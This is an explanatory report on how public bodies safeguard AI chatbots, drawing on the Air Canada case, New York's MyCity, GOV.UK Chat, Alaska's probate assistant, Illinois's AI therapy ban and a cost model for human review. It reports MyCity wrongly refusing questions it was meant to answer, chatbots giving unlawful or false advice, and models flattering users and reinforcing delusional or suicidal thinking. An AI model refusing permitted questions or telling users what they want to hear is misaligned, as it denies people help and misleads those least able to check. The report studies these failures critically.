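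In October, Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). They include prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The state is also bringing in outside evaluators, so it may not have to rely as much on a company's own physicians to judge the company's product.

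## Public chatbots: grounded answers that no one reviews

Prior review, which Utah requires in the first phase of its pilot, doesn't suit public chatbots, because people use them to get an answer at once. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and it handled more than 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks. If an official had to approve each answer, users would have to wait in a queue, as they do with a helpline. Organisations that run such services rely instead on grounding, tests before launch and checks after the answer has gone out.

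### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada gives no discount after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada did not pay it, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

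Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim succeeds if the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt this duty because it was selling a service to a consumer.

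Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, when it was only part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or how they would know which part to believe.

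The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (Two slips of $10 each in the arithmetic left Moffatt $20 short. The decision's own itemised costs give damages of $670.88.)

The ruling is a fairly weak precedent. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicted that small claims courts would probably not set the rules on AI and corporate liability. Air Canada relied on contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of them, so a company that prepared its defence more carefully might do better. Air Canada also disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on the website of Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman, describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

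Moffatt was a customer who relied on the answer. The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews goes further by holding Google responsible for false claims that its summaries showed to other people about two publishers, who objected. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the court treated these claims, which appeared in none of the cited sources, as Google's "own statements". Both decisions rejected the defence that a reader could have checked the answer. Google plans to appeal, according to London Mercury's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that regulators and insurers, as well as courts, are making businesses bear the cost of invented answers.

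Neither ruling settles what a government owes to people who rely on its chatbot. Rivers based the duty of care on a commercial relationship, and a city that answers questions free of charge could argue that it owes no such duty.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

Kevin Kim, who headed New York City's Department of Small Business Services, alluded to the Air Canada case at a panel in March 2024. "That can't happen to government," he said. The previous autumn, the city had launched a chatbot for business owners that was built on Microsoft's AI service, and had promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages.

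Reporters at The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's chatbot that month with questions a business owner might ask. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) describes more tests from the following week, in which the chatbot suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten if it told the customers.

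The reporters saw only the answers, so they couldn't tell whether the software had retrieved the wrong pages or the model had not used the right ones.

New York left the chatbot running. The city's technology office defended it by pointing to the site's disclaimers, according to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*. The city then strengthened the disclaimers, warning users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

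citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024) records a council hearing at which the technology office's witness, Alex Foard, could not describe any testing of the chatbot before its launch. The office later gave auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which was too brief to show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

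In summer 2024 the city replaced the chatbot's underlying model, GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 and made the chatbot decline questions outside its scope. Matthew Fraser, the city's technology chief, told the council that staff had looked up every instance of someone asking one of the questions in the press reports and had found few other bad answers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). But this search covered only the questions that reporters had thought of.

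The new limits caused a different problem. In its *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the New York City Comptroller found that the chatbot was refusing questions it was meant to answer. It replied that it had no information on rubbish collection, business licences or cash assistance because it was limited to city government topics. When auditors asked the same question about restaurant rubbish twice, it refused the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered fully when auditors used a more standard word order. The auditors warned that these faults would most affect people with learning disabilities or English as a second language.

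The city claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller recalculated the figure using all the questions people had asked, and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The city had also left out answers that its own staff had marked "Room for Improvement".

The city's and the auditors' figures for negative user feedback were even further apart, at about 2% and 71%, although both were based on much the same complaints. Neither figure comes close to measuring an error rate. In July and August 2025, users asked about 2,200 questions and pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button 70 times, 50 of them thumbs-down. The city divided the complaints by all responses, which counts everyone who pressed neither button as satisfied. The auditors divided them by the 70 button presses, but dissatisfied people may be more likely to press a button.

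The city seems to have shut the chatbot down to save money. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, looking for savings in January 2026, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had suggested the cut after seeing the reporting on it, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February, almost two years after the first reports that it gave unlawful advice.

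### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and officially launched the chatbot in May 2026. The chatbot now runs on Anthropic's Claude and answers only from the roughly 80,000 pages of guidance published on GOV.UK.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK app. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published content. On this measure, accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. The other 10% were not all false, because "inaccurate" answers often dealt with only part of the question.

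The team put the chatbot's answer rate at 88% for questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers it did give, then out of every 100 in-scope questions it answered about 79 accurately, gave 9 answers that fell short in some way and left 12 unanswered. At those rates, the first 15,000 questions after the launch would have produced about 1,300 answers that fell short, if all of them were in scope.

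The team reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot, enough to estimate accuracy to within about two percentage points. The satisfaction figures are much less certain. The team reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but it lists only 45 survey responses for the app, so those percentages would correspond to 33 and 29 people.

The 90% is also an average over all topics. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by LITRG, a British organisation that publishes tax guides, describes a small independent test in May 2026 that suggested lower accuracy on tax. Asked about £5,000 of bank interest, the chatbot correctly explained that this was below the level that requires a tax return and mentioned other reasons someone might need to file one. But it said that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax. A gift generally counts as a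 disposal at market value, so the giver may owe a lot of tax.

Another answer was misleading because of the order in which it gave the information. When asked whether a pensioner with a pension of £33,000 must give back their winter fuel payment, the chatbot began with "No", which is right only if the pensioner's total income is no more than £35,000. It then suggested checking this, but LITRG points out that some people will stop reading after the first line.

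The designers had tried to keep the chatbot away from personal advice. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the model sorts each message by intent, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer, then chooses from a fixed set of ways to respond. It gives a partial answer if the guidance covers only part of a question, and can ask what the user means if the question is ambiguous. One filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. These filters stopped all 508 attempts during the pilots to trick the chatbot into inappropriate or harmful answers. They did less about honest questions such as "do I need to give you back my heating payment?", which is about one person's case however the software labels it.

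The chatbot became available to app users on 26 March 2026, without publicity. The team monitored its performance before announcing it on 14 May, by which time more than 7,800 people had tried it, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). That is a little over 1% of the 563,000 registered app users reported in Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. In August the team still called the chatbot experimental and planned to start testing ways to bring it to the main website later in the year (Government Digital Service, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026).

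### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's courts chose a far narrower subject. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. Its developer turned the courts' own material into vetted pairs of questions and answers, but early versions still gave answers that went beyond that material. When asked where to find legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although the state has no law school.

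NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that a project planned for three months took well over a year. Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, said the chatbot had to be "100% accurate" because people would act on its answers and could suffer real harm. The courts had hoped it would match their human helpline staff, but gave that up because they weren't confident that its answers would be accurate and complete. They released the chatbot, AVA, in January 2026 as a guide to procedures and forms.

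| Service | What it draws on | Tests before launch | What it declines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Tribunal awarded damages for one wrong answer |
| MyCity | Over 2,000 city web pages, plus the 311 information service from 2025 | One-page summary of a 2023 test | From 2024, questions outside its scope | City removed it by February 2026 |
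| GOV.UK Chat | About 80,000 pages of GOV.UK guidance | Two public pilots with graded answers, plus attack tests | Advice, harmful questions, topics without guidance | Open to all app users, still experimental |
| AVA | Alaska courts' probate pages | 91 questions, later cut to 16 | Advice, predictions, other areas of law | Running since January 2026 with reduced aims |

### Substitutes for reviewing each answer

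Testing before launch is the closest substitute for reviewing answers before users see them, but a test predicts performance only on questions like the ones in it. The Government Digital Service graded answers to questions that real users had typed, while Alaska's team wrote its own 91 questions. Grading the answers took so long that staff cut the list to 16, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026).

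Sixteen correct answers out of 16 would be compatible with an error rate as high as 17%, by the method used above for Utah's renewals. For 91 out of 91, the limit would be about 3%. Both limits are too optimistic, because the developer had used the failures on these questions to improve AVA's answers. Passing the test afterwards shows that the developer fixed the old mistakes, but is weak evidence of how AVA would answer new questions. Staff can still use the short list to check for problems each time a developer retires one model and they have to switch to another.

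Blocking topics works best when the permitted subject is narrow. AVA can refuse everything except Alaskan probate, and its users can easily tell what it is for. MyCity's software had to recognise any question about city government, however people phrased it, and often failed. An unnecessary refusal wastes some of the user's time, which is usually better than unlawful advice. But someone who is told that the city has no information on cash assistance may conclude that no cash assistance is available.

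All four services give users links, but the Air Canada case shows that a link may not stop someone from relying on a wrong answer. The chatbot linked directly to the correct rule, yet Moffatt still relied on its answer, and the tribunal thought any reasonable customer might do the same. Links help people who already doubt the answer. The winter fuel example suggests that the answer's wording matters more. If the answer had begun "Only if your total income is above £35,000", even someone who stopped reading there would have seen the condition.

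Faster answers could make this worse. The Government Digital Service is considering showing the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, because users liked this in tests. The team acknowledges that it would first have to redesign some of its safety filters. A filter that checks the finished answer would run too late to stop users from reading an unsafe sentence near the start.

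Staff could handle much of what the model can't. Some people in the GOV.UK pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, which the chatbot does not yet offer. The team hopes eventually to connect users to the right department within the same conversation. Departments would then need staff to take those conversations, which limits how much work a chatbot can save.

People who review a chatbot's logs find errors that no one thought to test for. Legal experts reviewed more than 5,300 exchanges with Beagle Plus, a legal information chatbot in British Columbia, and corrected the mistakes they found. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, but attributes the gain to a newer model, so it is unclear how much the review contributed.

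Log reviewers also have to compare the answers to similar questions, or ask the questions again, because inconsistency doesn't show up in a single exchange. New York's weekly report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers, but auditors found some by asking the same question twice.

The larger weakness of log review is that it comes too late for the person who got the wrong answer. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page, the courts keep transcripts, may let outside organisations audit them, and tell users not to give their names. Leaving out names protects users' privacy but leaves the courts no obvious way to warn someone who is about to file the wrong form.

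### Instant answers and the people least able to check them

The argument for public chatbots is that the alternatives are often poor. The British government says its helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day. Kim made the same argument for MyCity, which people could use at any hour "without being put on hold". Some people in the GOV.UK pilots said the chatbot had saved them a phone call.

A phone call doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Moffatt rang Air Canada on the day of the first booking and learned the price of a bereavement fare, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about applying before travel. People who don't wait on hold may ask a commercial chatbot instead, and the Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used ones on questions about government. The most useful test of the argument would be to compare each chatbot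 with its own organisation's helpline staff, but none of these projects has published such a comparison.

The case against unreviewed public chatbots depends on who gets the wrong answers and what they do with them. Jevin West of the University of Washington told the Associated Press in 2024 that people give government "a different level of trust". An accountant who reads that a gift to a sister is free of tax will probably be suspicious, but someone who can't afford an accountant has less reason to doubt an official app, and is also one of the people the app is meant to help. MyCity's trouble with unusual word order raises a similar concern. Chatbots appeal to people who struggle with official prose mainly because they can ask questions in plain language, and an average accuracy score can hide poor results for those people.

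On balance, an instant answer is worth having when a mistake would do little harm and the user can correct it, as with finding a form or learning which office handles a permit. It is much harder to justify when the user is about to do something hard to undo, such as giving away a house or dismissing a worker. A public body could send those questions to staff, or reply only with the relevant page, and keep the rest of the service. It could also publish accuracy by topic. Since the soft launch, demand for GOV.UK Chat has been strongest on tax, driving and transport, and benefits, so the scores on those subjects matter more than the overall figure of 90%.

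At present the user carries most of the risk. LITRG says taxpayers remain responsible for complying with the rules whatever the chatbot tells them, and advises them to take screenshots of its answers, as Moffatt did in the case he won. A tax authority could take on some of the risk by agreeing not to fine anyone who acted in good faith on an answer from the government's chatbot and kept a copy.

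## AI therapy in Illinois: a use forbidden by law

Illinois has banned offering AI therapy to the public since Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act on 1 August 2025. The ban applies however good the software is and whoever supervises it, so a therapy provider cannot hand the riskiest questions to staff and let software answer the rest, as a public body can with its chatbot.

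### What the Act forbids and permits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The licensed professionals include psychologists, social workers and counsellors but not physicians, so it is unclear how the Act applies to psychiatrists.

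The Act also limits what those professionals may do with AI:

| Task for the AI | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing, routine messages | Allowed |
| Keeping records and therapy notes | Allowed, with written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed |
| Drafting recommendations or a treatment plan | Only if the professional reviews and approves the draft |
| Making therapeutic decisions independently | Forbidden |
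| Communicating therapeutically with clients | Forbidden |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Forbidden |

The Act therefore allows AI to draft treatment plans if a therapist reviews them first, but keeps it out of the conversation with clients altogether. The difference makes sense, because a therapist can read a draft plan before the client sees it, but approving every reply in a live chat would save the therapist little time.

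To get consent, the therapist must tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what purpose. The client must agree explicitly and can withdraw later. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent. Consent does not lift any of the bans, so a client who wants a chatbot to talk to between appointments can't authorise their therapist to provide one.

The Act's rule on mental states appears to forbid a fairly safe use, such as a model that reads the transcript of each session and alerts the therapist to signs of suicidal thinking they might have missed. This appears to be so even if the therapist would check every alert. Such a model would resemble the tool at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, which checked clinicians' work and left the decisions to them.

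The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) investigates suspected violations. After a hearing, it can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act gives injured people no right to sue, according to *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey from an app company.

The Act doesn't mention general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy". On a broad reading, the Act covers a chatbot that comforts a distressed user, because this is a service to improve the user's mental health, while on a narrower reading it applies only if the company offers its product as therapy. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025),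 a law firm's summary, describes the ban as covering therapeutic communication in a clinical or professional setting. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also takes the narrower view in IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, saying that people can still turn to ChatGPT for conversations that resemble therapy.

### The sponsors' reasons and the evidence of harm

Both chambers passed the bill unanimously. Its House sponsor, Bob Morgan, argued that people in crisis had unknowingly turned to AI for help and that it had pushed them towards dangerous behaviour, according to Bob Morgan for Illinois' *Illinois Becomes First State to Ban AI Therapists*. Kyle Hillman of the National Association of Social Workers, who lobbied for the bill, said in Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) that the state would quickly shut down someone who opened a corner shop and claimed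 to be a clinical social worker, yet it let an algorithm do the same work unregulated.

IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) cites a news report about a therapy chatbot that advised a fictional former addict to take a little methamphetamine as a way of coping with the week. The example shows that a chatbot can give such advice, but not how often real users receive it. The department also lists protecting therapists' jobs among the law's benefits, and the social workers' association helped to develop the law. This interest in limiting competition is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

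*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Chancellor, Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o against standards of good therapy. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. The researchers think the likely cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Therapists sometimes have to challenge a client's beliefs, and a client with delusions may struggle to notice when a chatbot fails to do so.

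Larger and newer models had the same problems, but every model tested dates from early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models fail. Chancellor and colleagues also argue that therapy depends on a relationship with someone who has an identity and something at stake, an objection that would apply to any model, however accurate.

Much of the evidence of harm concerns products not sold as therapy. Axios mentions a man who took ketamine after ChatGPT told him to. A 2024 lawsuit alleges that chatbots on Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, reinforced a child's suicidal thoughts before he killed himself. Under the narrower reading of the Act, ChatGPT stays available in Illinois, but a chatbot that psychologists designed and tested as a treatment does not.

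### The Therabot trial

The best evidence for a therapy chatbot comes from Dartmouth College, where researchers trained Therabot on examples of good therapeutic practice. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 American adults through social media advertisements. The participants had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

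After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Users at risk of an eating disorder had 19% fewer concerns about their weight and body image, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

These percentages measure change from users' own starting condition, so they include any recovery that would have happened without Therabot. Comparison with the waiting list corrects for this, and Therabot users in all three groups improved significantly more than the people on it. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the chatbot's therapy from the effect of getting any attention at all. Heinz and colleagues call for one trial with an active comparison group and another that compares Therabot with the same amount of in-person therapy. Until then, senior author Nicholas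 Jacobson's claim that the results match the best outpatient therapy relies on comparisons with other studies.

Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist. This is some evidence that such a bond doesn't require a human, although a user can feel understood by a chatbot that is giving bad advice.

A person monitored every interaction with Therabot, Newsday reports. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. About 101 people used the app and sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in all. Staff therefore made about one correction for every 2,000 messages, or one for every eight users. Therabot replied at any hour, so the review was probably retrospective, with staff correcting responses after users had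 read them, though presumably soon after.

The trial supports the use of a chatbot monitored by trained people, but provides little evidence about an unmonitored one. The lead author, Michael Heinz, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". The Illinois Act makes no exception for a monitored chatbot or a clinical trial. Jacobson told Newsday that the state offers developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective.

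Further trials may settle some of this. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reported in July that several more Therabot trials, in different clinical settings, were finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Heinz have since founded a company to bring Therabot to the public, so they have a financial interest in the outcome.

### What happened after the ban

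Companies responded quickly. Ash's makers, who market the app as the first AI designed for therapy, stopped accepting users in Illinois and told them that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Earkick stayed in Illinois but changed its website's description of its chatbot, a cartoon panda, from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care".

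If a company can comply by changing its wording, the Act works partly as a rule on advertising. Such a rule has some value, because people may trust a "counsellor" more than a self-care app, but new wording does nothing to improve the replies. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, questioned in the Daily Herald whether companies could comply just by putting disclaimers on their websites. Gerke doubts that a $10,000 fine is enough to deter companies, though she sees the withdrawals from Illinois as a sign that the law has had an effect.

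It is unclear whether IDFPR has fined anyone. A state can also act against a fake therapist without banning AI therapy. Some Character.AI characters present themselves as therapists or doctors, and officials have pursued the company under other laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's owner for practising medicine without a licence (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, 2026). The state's licensing law lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone. In October, Illinois's attorney general joined 39 others in asking for privacy and safety protections in any sale of the company, which is now bankrupt (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

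Other states have also banned AI therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as well as Illinois. Nevada's law took effect in July 2025, a month before the Illinois Act. Moen describes Tennessee's law as a single sentence against advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional, which is narrower than a ban on AI therapy. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI psychotherapy, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

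It is also unclear whether fewer people in Illinois now take their problems to a chatbot. *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that, by some estimates, one in eight American teenagers and young adults do so. If a ban moves them from a therapy app to a general chatbot, whether it helps them depends on which is safer.

In an invented example, 1,000 people use a therapy app that seriously harms 5 of them a year, and a general chatbot would harm 10. If the state bans the app, and 600 people switch to the chatbot while 400 stop using either, the expected number harmed rises from 5 to 6. With these rates, the ban reduces harm only if fewer than half switch. But the chatbot may be safer than the app, because a large developer may test its model more thoroughly than a small app company can. In that case, the ban reduces harm even if everyone switches.

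### Utah's conditions

Utah permits mental health chatbots but regulates how companies run them, under a law that took effect in May 2025. According to Moen's summary, a chatbot must disclose that it is AI before someone first uses it, again after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. Companies may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements. A company that files a safety policy with the state can use the policy as a defence. Fines go up to $2,500 per violation.

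These conditions keep careful developers in the market and protect users' privacy, but they do much less to protect users from harmful replies. Experiments with other kinds of question suggest that a disclaimer makes people more cautious but doesn't help them recognise a wrong answer. Ibarra describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that claims expertise in empathy. Small print below tells users to treat everything it says as fiction, but someone in distress could read that notice and still follow the advice.

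Moen's list of conditions includes neither a clinical trial nor staff who read the conversations. Utah was stricter with its pilot for prescription renewals, in which a physician checked every decision at first.

### When a ban is the better choice

A ban is easiest to justify when errors do severe and lasting harm, the user can't detect them, no reviewer can act in time, and people have a tolerable alternative. An unmonitored chatbot that talks to someone with delusions or suicidal thoughts meets most of these conditions. A bad reply could contribute to a death, the person may mistake it for support, and it arrives within seconds, before anyone could review it. It is harder to say whether the person has a tolerable alternative. By comparison, Anthropic's ban on using its models to suggest criminal sentences deprives people of little, because a judge will decide the sentence anyway.

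For many people who want therapy, the alternative to AI is no care. Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A therapist with 40 appointments a week could see each of them once every 40 weeks. Almost three-quarters of Therabot users were receiving no other treatment. Banning AI therapy does not increase the number of therapists, and Jacobson argues that defending the status quo makes little sense when the existing system "is really failing folks".

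Hillman replies that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, and that offering a bot to people with serious illness because of a staff shortage is "such a privileged position". The argument is persuasive when applied to people in immediate danger, who can reach a human crisis line by phone or text at any hour. It is weaker for someone with moderate anxiety and no prospect of an appointment, because a bad reply would do that person less harm and a tool that works would help them more.

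Illinois could keep its ban on unmonitored AI therapy but exempt chatbots that have succeeded in a randomised trial, provided trained staff read the conversations. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Newsday that chatbots with a scientific basis, expert input and human monitoring could help people before they reach a crisis, but that the commercial market did not yet offer such chatbots.

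Monitoring would still take scarce staff time. If reading each exchange in the Therabot trial took 20 seconds (an invented figure), staff would have needed about 146 hours to read them all. Participants spent around 620 hours using the app, so staff could look after roughly four times as many people by monitoring it as by providing those hours of therapy themselves. That would ease a shortage of 1,600 patients per provider but not come close to ending it.

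## How to choose a safeguard, worked through with numbers

Where the law permits a use, the deployer still has to choose between review, grounding, both, or leaving the work to people. The cases so far suggest doing this in six steps:

1. Define which errors are harmful, and estimate how much harm each one does.
2. Measure how often the model makes them on the deployer's own cases.
3. Measure how often staff make them now, without the model.
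4. Test how many of the model's errors reviewers catch.
5. Calculate the cost of each arrangement.
6. Keep measuring after launch.

A deployer has to provide at least the review required by the EU AI Act, professional rules or the developer's policy, even if the calculation shows that it costs more than it saves.

### Harmful errors and how often they happen

Suppose a pension administrator wants a model to write letters telling members what they would receive if they retired at a given age. (All figures in this example are invented.) Before testing the model, the administrator should write down what counts as a harmful error, since staff will be tempted to excuse borderline answers once they have seen them. A pension figure that is too high counts, because a member may resign after reading it, but a misspelt street name does not.

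The estimate of harm should include what the member loses as well as what the administrator pays. If only one misled member in ten claims compensation, an administrator that counts only its own payments will underestimate the harm roughly tenfold.

The test cases should be a random sample of real requests, with answers an expert has checked. A few dozen are not enough, because even 300 letters without a harmful error would show only that the error rate is below about 1%, by the 3/n rule used for Utah's renewals.

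Chatrath and colleagues tested AI systems on audits of patient records. To avoid overstating performance, they split their 750 cases in half, used one half to choose how much human review each system needed, and tested that choice on the other. A system passed only if its result still cleared the target after allowing for sampling error. With people reviewing 11% of its cases, GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% against a target of 76%, but it failed because its true score could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%. When the researchers picked arrangements that only just met a target on the first half, 46% passed on the second, compared with 95% when they required a margin of five percentage points on the first half.

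### The basic calculation

The calculation needs four quantities:

- p, the share of outputs with a harmful error
- h, the average harm per error
- s, the catch rate
- c, the cost of reviewing one output

Without review, the expected cost of an output is p × h. With review, it is c + p × (1 − s) × h, because the deployer pays for every review and reviewers still miss some errors. Review therefore lowers the expected cost when p × s × h is greater than c.

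For the pension letters, let h be $5,000, s be 60% and c be $20, the cost of 12 minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour.

| Cost per letter | Model wrong 2% of the time | Model wrong 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without review | $100 | $10 |
| Reviewer's time | $20 | $20 |
| Expected harm that reviewers miss | $40 | $4 |
| Total with review | $60 | $24 |

Review saves $40 a letter with the weaker model but loses $14 a letter with the better one. It breaks even when the model's error rate is 0.67%.

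These totals mean little until the administrator compares them with present practice. If employees working without the model spend $40 of time on each letter and get 1% of letters wrong, each letter costs an average of $90. The weaker model would cost more than that without review ($100) and less with it ($60). If employees got only 0.2% of letters wrong, their average would fall to $50, and the administrator should not use the weaker model, even with review.

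### Delay, spoiled outputs and grounding

Review also makes people wait, and reviewers sometimes change a correct output into a wrong one. Suppose the wait costs members an average of $15 a letter, and reviewers spoil 0.5% of the correct letters, each causing the same $5,000 of harm. With the weaker model, the spoiled letters add an average of $24.50 a letter (98% × 0.5% × $5,000). The total with review rises from $60 to $99.50 a letter, only $0.50 less than the $100 without it.

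A spoiling rate of 0.5% is low compared with the dermatology study, in which doctors ended with a wrong answer in about 10% of the cases where the model was right. A deployer that counts the errors its reviewers catch but not the ones they introduce will overestimate the value of review.

Grounding lowers p and can also make review cheaper. Suppose that giving the model the pension scheme's rules and the member's record costs $2 a letter and cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, and that a reviewer can check the cited passages in 3 minutes instead of 12. The table leaves out delay and spoiled letters.

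| Arrangement | Error rate before review | Cost per letter |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2% | $100 |
| Review only | 2% | $60 |
| Grounding only | 0.5% | $27 |
| Grounding and 12-minute review | 0.5% | $32 |
| Grounding and 3-minute review | 0.5% | $17 |

Once grounding is in place, the full review costs more than it saves, but the short review saves more than it costs. The $17 figure assumes that a short review catches as many errors as a long one, which is doubtful. A reviewer who only compares the letter with the member's record will miss an error in the record itself. Still, at $5 a letter, the short review has to catch only a fifth of the errors to be worth doing.

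### Where averages mislead

A model can make errors much more often for one group than it does on average. Suppose the rate of 0.2% comes from 10,000 letters, with 9 errors among 9,000 members who worked without a break and 11 among 1,000 who took career breaks. At the average rate, review isn't worth its cost. But the error rate for members with career breaks is 1.1%, and reviewing their letters would cut the cost per letter from $55 to $42. The administrator should do the calculation separately for each group, then either review the letters to members with career breaks or fix whatever causes the errors.

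Average harm can also mislead. Suppose that 98 of every 100 errors cost the member $1,000 each, and the other two each lead a member to give up a guaranteed pension permanently, at a loss of $201,000. The average is still $5,000. A team of reviewers that catches 60 small errors and neither large one prevents 12% of the harm, while a team that catches 58 small errors and both large ones has the same 60% catch rate but prevents 92%. With the weaker model, the first team prevents $12 of harm per letter, less than the $20 it costs, and the second prevents $92.

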